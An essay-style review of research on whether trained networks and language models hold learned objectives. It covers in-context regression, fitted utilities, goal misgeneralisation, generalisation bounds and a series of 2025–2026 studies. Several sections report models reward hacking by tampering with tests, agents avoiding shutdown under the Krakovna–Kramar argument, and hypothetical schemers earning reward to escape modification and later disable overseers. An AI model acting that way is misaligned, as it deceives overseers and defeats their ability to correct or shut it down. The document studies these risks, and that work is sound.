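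The inner loss need not be squared error just because the outer loss is. With a squared training loss, the network should predict the mean of the possible answers. In the noisy experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, the weights and the noise both had normal distributions, so ridge regression gives this mean if its penalty on large weights equals the noise variance divided by the weight variance. If the two variances are equal, our three points give a slope of 11/(5 + 1), or about 1.83, instead of the 2.2 they give without a penalty. When the noise or the spread of the weights changed, the transformer's predictions followed those of ridge regression with the best penalty for the new problem.

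If the engineers had trained the network on absolute error, a perfectly trained network would still do ridge regression, because the median of a normal distribution is also its mean. If they had kept squared error but used noise with occasional huge outliers, least squares would no longer be the best method. The squared error inside the network therefore reflects the kind of data it was trained on, and someone who found it could not infer which loss the engineers had used.

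In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) extended the work to a task closer to language modelling. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of numbers generated by simulated systems that change over time. They hypothesised that a transformer uses gradient descent on the squared errors within the sequence so far to fit a rule for getting from each item to the next, then applies that rule to the latest item. Fitting such a rule requires pairs of neighbouring items, but the network receives the items one at a time.

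Von Oswald and colleagues predicted from their theory that the early layers would learn to pair neighbouring items. After training, a linear probe on the first layer's output at the 50th item could recover the 49th almost perfectly, but not earlier ones. When each item revealed only part of the system's state, so that a good prediction needed a longer history, the probe could recover the previous four. The researchers made their prediction before the experiment, which counts in the theory's favour, although many other algorithms would also need to compare neighbouring items.

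### Is it really gradient descent?

Later work casts doubt on whether trained transformers use the algorithms that fit their predictions. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) summarises a 2024 study that used adversarial attacks, which make small changes to the examples to cause a large error. If a transformer were running a textbook regression algorithm, an attack on either should usually work on the other. The attacks transferred poorly, both between transformers and textbook algorithms and between transformers trained from different random starting points, so systems that agree on ordinary problems can apparently reach their answers in different ways.

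Researchers have also proposed that transformers calculate the answer directly. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x, and a network could compute this formula without gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that does so, and calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". Training did not reliably reproduce the direct construction either, since in one run the network may not have divided by the variance in the intended way.

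*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) finds that gradient descent needs four steps to do about as well as a two-layer transformer that uses the direct solution. With the best-known construction, even a three-layer transformer can run only two steps, so the two-layer network seems too small to reach its accuracy by gradient descent.

This difference affects whether a network counts as a learned optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary training algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible parameters, so a network that improved a slope over many steps would arguably count too. A network that divided a covariance by a variance would not, because it would compute only one slope. The single attention layer is a doubtful case because it moves in the direction that lowers squared error but never calculates a squared error or compares two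 slopes. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network is searching for anything even in this very simple problem, where they can inspect every weight.

### Utility functions for language models

Language models can answer questions about what they prefer, so researchers can test them much as economists test people. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Center for AI Safety, applied this approach to 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth. The researchers showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, to measure how often the model chose each outcome. The models, all now old, included 18 open ones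 and five proprietary ones, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To these proportions they fitted a model of choice in which utilities vary at random from one occasion to the next. The utility of an outcome x has a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The first should beat the second 84% of the time, and the second should beat the third equally often. The first should then beat the third 98% of the time, and an experimenter can check that prediction against choices left out of the fit.

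This makes the fitted utilities more informative than the artificial functions that can fit any behaviour. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fit uses only two numbers per outcome to predict a model's choices across all of them. If those choices were haphazard, the predictions would fail.

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences were more consistent in more capable models, as ranked by a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility, even when the probabilities were unstated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for particular candidates. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option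 with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues then looked for the utilities inside the models. They recorded a model's activations as it read a single outcome, and trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. The probes' predictions matched the model's choices better in larger models and in deeper layers. In the largest models, they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that utility representations exist inside these models.

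The probes show that information about the choices is present before the model has anything to compare. But encoding how good or bad an event is also helps a network predict human writing, since people write differently about asteroid strikes and kayaks. The probe might be detecting this general knowledge, whether or not the model uses it to choose between A and B. An experimenter could test this by raising the encoded value of the kayak and checking whether the model then chose it over things it used to prefer.

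Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by further training. They used a language model to simulate a panel of American citizens, then trained a smaller model to match the panel's votes. Its agreement with the panel's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. They describe this as reshaping the model's underlying utilities, but the training rewarded particular answers and adjusted the parameters in whatever way produced them. The result shows that the preferences can change and that the change carries over to similar questions, but not that the states the probes found had caused the original choices.

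These utilities also differ from the training loss. Language models first learn to predict text, and the loss for that task assigns no value to kayaks or lives. If the utilities are real goals, then training produced goals that differ from its own objective, as Yudkowsky expected.

### Do the preferences survive rewording?

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a smaller version of it the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and option labels, and in the middle of long software tasks. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these conditions, far more than random rankings did.

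When outcomes differ this much in value, two wordings can produce highly correlated utilities even if they agree only on which outcomes are good and which are bad. Suppose half the outcomes are good, with an average utility of 1, and half are bad, with an average of −1. If the utilities within each half have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated across the two wordings, the overall correlation is still 0.8. To learn whether finer preferences survive rewording, we would need the correlation among outcomes of similar value.

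Order had a larger effect. When the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to choose A whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose, and found that averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models had a bias towards one letter that overwhelmed their weaker preferences, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

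The answers also depend on which character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular politicians, without changing its parameters. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. A fitted utility function may therefore describe the character a model is presenting, which another prompt can replace.

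*Revealed Rationality* (2026), by the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews, reviews other researchers' tests of consistency, which have had mixed results. It reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in language models, though models that reasoned more before answering violated them less. Yamin and colleagues (2026) asked models for both probabilities and decisions, and found that the stated probabilities did not fully explain the decisions. Another study found that assigning a model an expert role, such as economist, made its spending choices less consistent.

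### Training a model to satisfy the axioms

Andrews proposes using representation theorems during training. Engineers would give a model invented choice problems, measure how much its answers violate a theorem's axioms, and add the result to the training loss as a penalty. They would not need to know the right answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's answers are consistent with one another.

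He describes penalties for inconsistency in beliefs, in preferences and in the two together. The penalty for beliefs uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem on Dutch books, the sets of bets that exploit inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and also 0.6 to no rain. Someone could sell it a bet on each outcome that pays 50p if it wins. At the model's prices, each bet costs 30p, so the seller collects 60p, pays out 50p and makes 10p whatever the weather. The penalty is this guaranteed profit divided by the sum of the two possible payouts, £1, which gives 0.1.

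The penalty for preferences uses a theorem about shopping by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model has £10 to spend on tea and coffee. When tea costs £2 and coffee £1, it buys four teas and two coffees. When the prices are reversed, it buys two teas and four coffees. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for £8, so it seems to prefer each basket to the other. No utility function that increases with the amount of tea and coffee can fit these choices. The contradiction disappears if we ignore comparisons with baskets that cost at least 80% of the budget. The penalty is the remaining 20%, or 0.2.

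The third penalty applies to investments that pay off in different states of the world, and is zero only if a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for money explain all the choices. The theorem behind it, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, also requires that each extra pound adds no more utility than the last. Andrews would also count it as a violation if a model changed its answer when the same problem was reworded. He suggests testing a model within one role at a time, since it isn't clear that its answers in different roles should agree.

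Andrews reports no training experiment, so we don't know whether the penalties would work. If they did, the theorems would guarantee that some utility function fits the model's answers to the test problems, but many functions might fit them equally well. He stresses that the resulting objective could be terrible. It would also differ from the model's training loss, which would contain the penalties and whatever else the engineers included.

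### Models that write about their graders

Developers have reported that some language models mention the grader in their written reasoning, for example by trying to predict what an automatic test will check before they write a program. This shows that the model has information about how its work might be scored, which may well affect its answer. But the model could have learned about tests from ordinary text, and a prediction about one test is not an encoding of the loss that trained the network over millions of examples. The model could also aim for a high score as a means to another goal, as a student may write what the examiner wants to read in order to become a doctor. The written reasoning may also leave out much of the calculation that produces the answer. Researchers could learn more by changing the model's information about the grader and checking whether its answers change to match,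 including on tasks where a high score requires failing to do what the user asked.

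## What optimal training behaviour implies for new inputs

The fifth step of the argument was that a trained system will pursue the same objective on new inputs. To test it, let us grant perfect training and put curves on the menu as well as lines, so that a model can fit (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 5) exactly. The curve y = 1.5x² − 0.5x passes through all three points. So does

f(x) = 1.5x² − 0.5x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

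for every number c, because the last term is zero when x is 0, 1 or 2. All these curves have a squared error of zero, the lowest possible. But at x = 10 the last term is c × 10 × 9 × 8, so the prediction is 145 + 720c.

| c | Squared error on the three points | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 505 |
| 1 | 0 | 865 |

Perfect training therefore excludes no prediction at x = 10. To get any number t, set c to (t − 145)/720.

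All these curves have the same behavioural utility, because a curve's utility is its data-fixed loss with the sign reversed, and that loss depends only on the curve's heights at 0, 1 and 2. We could add a term for the squared error at x = 10, but we would need to know the correct answer there. If it is 145, the curve with c = 0 is best, and if it is 865, the curve with c = 1 is best. We can't get that answer from the formula for squared error or from the training data. Fixing the dataset answered Davis's question, "squared error of what?", only for the inputs in the dataset.

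### Why training returns one curve and not another

Training a model produces a single curve, so something other than the loss must determine which one. The menu of available curves partly determines it. If the menu contains only quadratics, c has to be zero and the prediction is 145. If it contains only lines, the best one predicts 24.5.

The training method also affects predictions for new inputs. Suppose the menu contains all cubics, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³, and gradient descent starts with every coefficient at zero. With a small enough step size, it approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, because it moves the coefficients only in directions that change a training prediction. That fit has c = 11/28, or about 0.39, and predicts about 428 at x = 10.

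Now write the same cubics as

a₀ + a₁x + a₂x(x − 1) + a₃x(x − 1)(x − 2).

Here a₃ has no effect on the three training predictions, so its gradient is always zero and it keeps its starting value. Gradient descent approaches the curve with c = 0, which predicts 145 at x = 10. Changing only the engineer's choice of parameterization, with the same data, loss, menu and starting function, changes that prediction by nearly 300.

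Machine learning researchers call such tendencies inductive biases. Neural networks also have them, but nobody can derive them with a few lines of algebra.

An objective encoded inside a network could also determine what it does on new inputs. The transformers that learned regression fit a new slope for each new prompt. If we know the procedure such a network follows, we can predict its answers for datasets it has never received, and even some of its failures. This is why the two senses of "represent" differ so much in predictive value. A behavioural utility function inferred from the training data summarises outputs we already have, whereas an explicit internal representation helps to produce the next output, so it gives us a reason to expect a particular output at x = 10. That prediction can still be wrong, since a network might stop using the encoded objective in unfamiliar conditions.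 It also depends on the encoded objective, which may not be the training loss.

### Agents that keep their skill

Some experiments with game-playing agents show the same ambiguity. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

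Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Getting stuck against a wall would have been a failure of capability instead.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin much less often. Agents trained without such levels still collected it somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, also found a slight advantage over its baseline, although its agent ran straight past the coin. The paper suggests that the advantage may come from skill at avoiding hazards rather than a weak interest in coins.

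In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the training reward favoured neither colour nor shape.

Evidence from similar environments suggests that the agents were not simply confused by the new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scored its agents on a proxy goal that had correlated with reward in training. The agents that did badly on the true goal still did well on the proxy, although training had never used the proxy as a reward.

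In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) defined goal misgeneralisation without assuming that the system contains a goal. On their definition, a system misgeneralises if it could perform the intended task in a new setting after a little tuning, but its behaviour there fits some other task. In one of their experiments, an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

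In another case, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and losing reward, even though it could observe its recent reward.

The effect isn't limited to reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?"

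### Preferences that the reward never tested

These experiments each tested one or two rival goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, mapped agents' preferences much more fully. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents had one training stage, and the other 96 had a second stage with a goal chosen separately from the first. Each training maze contained only one object, so the reward never depended on choosing between objects.

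Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran 100 trials per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as depending only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

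So something very like a utility function described these agents' behaviour on new inputs and made successful predictions. But Brown and Young fitted it to choices in the new mazes. They could not have derived it from the training reward, which was compatible with any ranking of the objects absent from training.

The scores did depend on training in other ways. Shape usually affected agents' preferences more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Values from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could substantially change the agent's final preferences. Brown and Young's simple model of how such values grow during training predicted agents' preferences from their training histories with only a few adjustable quantities. That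 is encouraging for predicting goals, but the mazes were deliberately simple, and the model requires much more information than the fact that the agent did well in training.

### Language models in new contexts

Removing a single sentence from the prompt can be enough to change how a language model behaves. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles in which they could cheat by tampering with the test that checked their answers. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut the designers did not intend. During training, each prompt contained an extra sentence about the test passing, and the models cheated almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence, the cheating almost stopped. Anyone who had concluded from the training behaviour that the models wanted to pass the test by any available means would have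 wrongly predicted that they would keep cheating.

Behaviour can also spread well beyond the task that training rewarded. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that language models which learned to reward hack also became more misaligned on the paper's other evaluations. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the models hacked but scored about as well on those evaluations as models that had never hacked. The researchers also tried to teach a model this attitude beforehand by training it on invented documents. The model then said that hacking was compatible with good behaviour, even under adversarial questioning, but the misalignment still spread.

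*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained copies of a Llama model to mention goblins in their answers, each under a different system message (the standing instruction placed before a conversation). The copies then differed widely in how often they mentioned goblins under other system messages, depending on the message used in training.

The model's state before training also affects what it does on new inputs, just as a different starting point would lead gradient descent to a different c for our cubics. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model saved at different points in its original training and trained each on the same examples of insecure code. Some copies became measurably more misaligned in general, while others became slightly safer.

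These models had not reached a minimum of their training loss, so they don't test step 5 exactly as stated. But they do suggest that the freedom in our cubics matters in practice.

### Goals compatible with training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call training ambiguous between two objectives if both make exactly the same policies optimal under every condition used in training. Suppose training is ambiguous between two objectives that conflict badly in some new condition. If the training method might return any agent that is optimal in training, it might return one that optimises the wrong objective in the new condition.

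In one example, a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's judgements. If the engineer made no mistakes in the training set, predicting whether the code works and predicting what the engineer would say earn the same score. The two predictions differ only on code whose bugs the engineer would miss. The theorem shows that the model could learn to predict the engineer's judgement instead of whether the code works, but it doesn't show that this is likely, because real training methods favour some optimal agents over others.

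To say what is likely, we need to assume something about which goal training selects. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, do this in the argument behind Krakovna's exchange with Turner. It has five premises:

1. The agent learns a goal during training. The goal assigns a reward to each state of the environment and may differ from the training reward.
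2. The goal belongs to the *training-compatible set*, which contains every goal for which the agent's actions in training were optimal.
3. Training picks the goal at random from this set, with every member equally likely.
4. The agent then finds itself in a new state where it can either shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it visited in training.
5. There are finitely many states and actions, rewards are never negative, and the agent gives enough weight to later rewards.

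The agent will probably avoid shutdown. Suppose it can either shut down or go to one of three rooms and stay there, and each reward counts for 90% as much as it would have one step earlier. Staying in a room forever is then worth ten times the room's per-step reward, while shutting down earns its reward only once. The agent still shuts down if its goal assigns 20 to shutdown and 1, 1.5 and 0.5 to the rooms, because the best room is then worth only 15.

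Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room makes that room worth 200 and shutdown worth 1, so the agent carries on. The new goal is still in the training-compatible set, because none of these states occurred in training. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of each of the other two rooms gives two more goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar prove that no two goals favouring shutdown produce the same swapped goal, so at least three-quarters of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With n such rooms, the proportion is at least n/(n + 1).

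The proof depends on step 5 being false, because if optimal behaviour in training fixed the agent's objective everywhere, nobody could swap the rewards of unseen states.

Premise 3 is hard to believe as it stands, because gradient descent gave c = 0.39 or c = 0 depending on how we wrote the cubics, rather than a random value. Krakovna and Kramar call the premise a simplification and ask for research that relaxes it.

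The more basic objection is to premise 1. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the result assumes that the trained agent acquires *some* goal and acts on it. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but that fact alone doesn't support the result's probabilities. Suppose a single door leads to all three rooms, so that the agent's only options are the door and shutdown. It shuts down at most a quarter of the time if we pick its goal at random, but half the time if we pick its behaviour at random. In both cases we can describe the agent afterwards as maximising some reward, but only the first calculation depends on the agent having acquired a goal that determines what it does.

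Even an agent that has a goal may be hard to predict this way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but proves that no such generally useful goal ranks all the options an agent might face. Knowing that an agent tends to seek power would therefore not tell us what it will do in many situations. According to the paper, the idea is likely to be more predictive if an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

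### Motives that selection leaves open

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, addresses the same uncertainty without assuming that all compatible goals are equally likely. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a system that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward. To predict which patterns will influence a system once it is in use, one considers how much each would contribute to its own strengthening and how likely it was to arise.

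Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a coding system that earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from another model. Three very different sorts of motivation could lead it to do equally well, or nearly so:

- A *reward-seeker* wants the reward itself, or something closely connected to it.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, such as power, and earns reward so that its developers will release it unchanged.
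- A *kludge* has a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, which together produce high-reward behaviour.

Once deployed, a schemer might try to disable its overseers as soon as it could, while a kludge might keep behaving much as it did in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, says this is the reason to ask about motives at all, since nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results later.

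The motive that developers intended may not be among those that would produce optimal training behaviour. If a test contains an error, a system that does what its developers want will score lower than one that does whatever passes the test. However, training is never perfect, so a motive that earns slightly less reward can survive. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models don't learn certain hacks during training because they never happen to try them.

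Selection for optimal training behaviour can't determine which of these motives a model has, so we have to look at other considerations. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to encode than many special ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers over kludges. There are far more possible long-term goals than forms of reward-seeking, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time why earning reward serves its goal, so a training process that favours quick computation may favour reward-seekers and kludges. Mallen and Shlegeris don't quantify these considerations, and they seem hard to weigh against each other without experiments.

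Some experiments could separate the motives. Developers might credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful, a choice that ordinary training doesn't include, much like Brown and Young's mazes with two objects. A reward-seeker would accept, while a system that cared about being released would refuse in order to hide its motives. A well-behaved system would refuse too, so a refusal wouldn't show which of these two the system was.

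Mallen and Shlegeris concede in a footnote that motivations in their sense, like behavioural utility functions, can fit any behaviour. They regard this as useful because it lets them describe habits and goals in the same terms. The model leaves out changes that a system might make to its own motives by reflecting on them, and the follow-up suggests that these could matter most.

### When new inputs resemble the old ones

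A defender of step 5 can fairly object that x = 10 is an extreme test. Engineers mostly want a model to perform well on inputs like those in training, and there are guarantees for such inputs.

Suppose the loss on any example lies between 0 and 1, and engineers test a finished model on n new examples drawn independently from the training distribution. By a standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the average loss on the test is within

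√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the model's true average loss on that distribution. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.014.

The examples used in training provide weaker evidence, because engineers chose the model for doing well on them. If they chose from M candidates, replacing 2 with 2M in the formula gives a margin that holds for all the candidates at once. With 1,000 candidates, the margin is 0.023, so a model whose training loss was within 0.01 of the best candidate's is within 0.01 + 2 × 0.023 = 0.056 of the best on new examples, and near-optimality carries over in this sense. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, though, M is so large that even a million training examples give a margin above 3, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. Theorists have sharper methods, but engineers can avoid the problem by keeping some examples back for testing.

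The guarantee also covers moderate changes in how common each input is. If no input becomes more than k times as common as it was in training, the average loss grows by at most a factor of k. For example, an average loss of 0.01 stays at or below 0.05 when k is 5. No such k exists for an input that never occurred in training, so the guarantee doesn't cover x = 10.

These guarantees concern averages. A kind of input that appears once in a thousand examples can add at most 0.001 to the average loss, far less than the margin of 0.014, so a model could fail on it every time and still pass the test. The guarantees also concern performance, and don't require the model to have an objective.

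In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict when an agent does have an objective and the observer knows it. They assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are accurate in the training environment, and that it does whatever it believes will best serve its objective.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Among these, one treatment always works and the other works half the time. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at that level. It seems obvious that the AI will choose the treatment that always worked. But nobody has observed how the other 60% respond at that level, so the AI could believe anything about them. If p is the proportion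 of patients who had that level in training, the AI must think the first treatment better than the second by at least

p + 0.5p − 1.

At p = 0.4 this is −0.4, so the AI might prefer either treatment. If p were 0.8, it would be 0.2, and the observer could rule out the second treatment. The more common the new situation was in training, the more the observer can predict.

Even an agent that keeps its objective can therefore behave unpredictably, because training may leave its beliefs about new situations as undetermined as c. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows something about the patients has changed, but nobody has specified how, the observer can't rule out any treatment as the AI's choice.

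The analysis also covers an AI that has learned a slightly different objective from the one its developers measured. Suppose that whenever a patient recovers by the developers' measure, there is at least a 90% chance that this also counts as a success under the AI's objective. The lower bound then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If there is no known connection between the two objectives, the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can predict no more than someone who has never seen the AI treat a patient.
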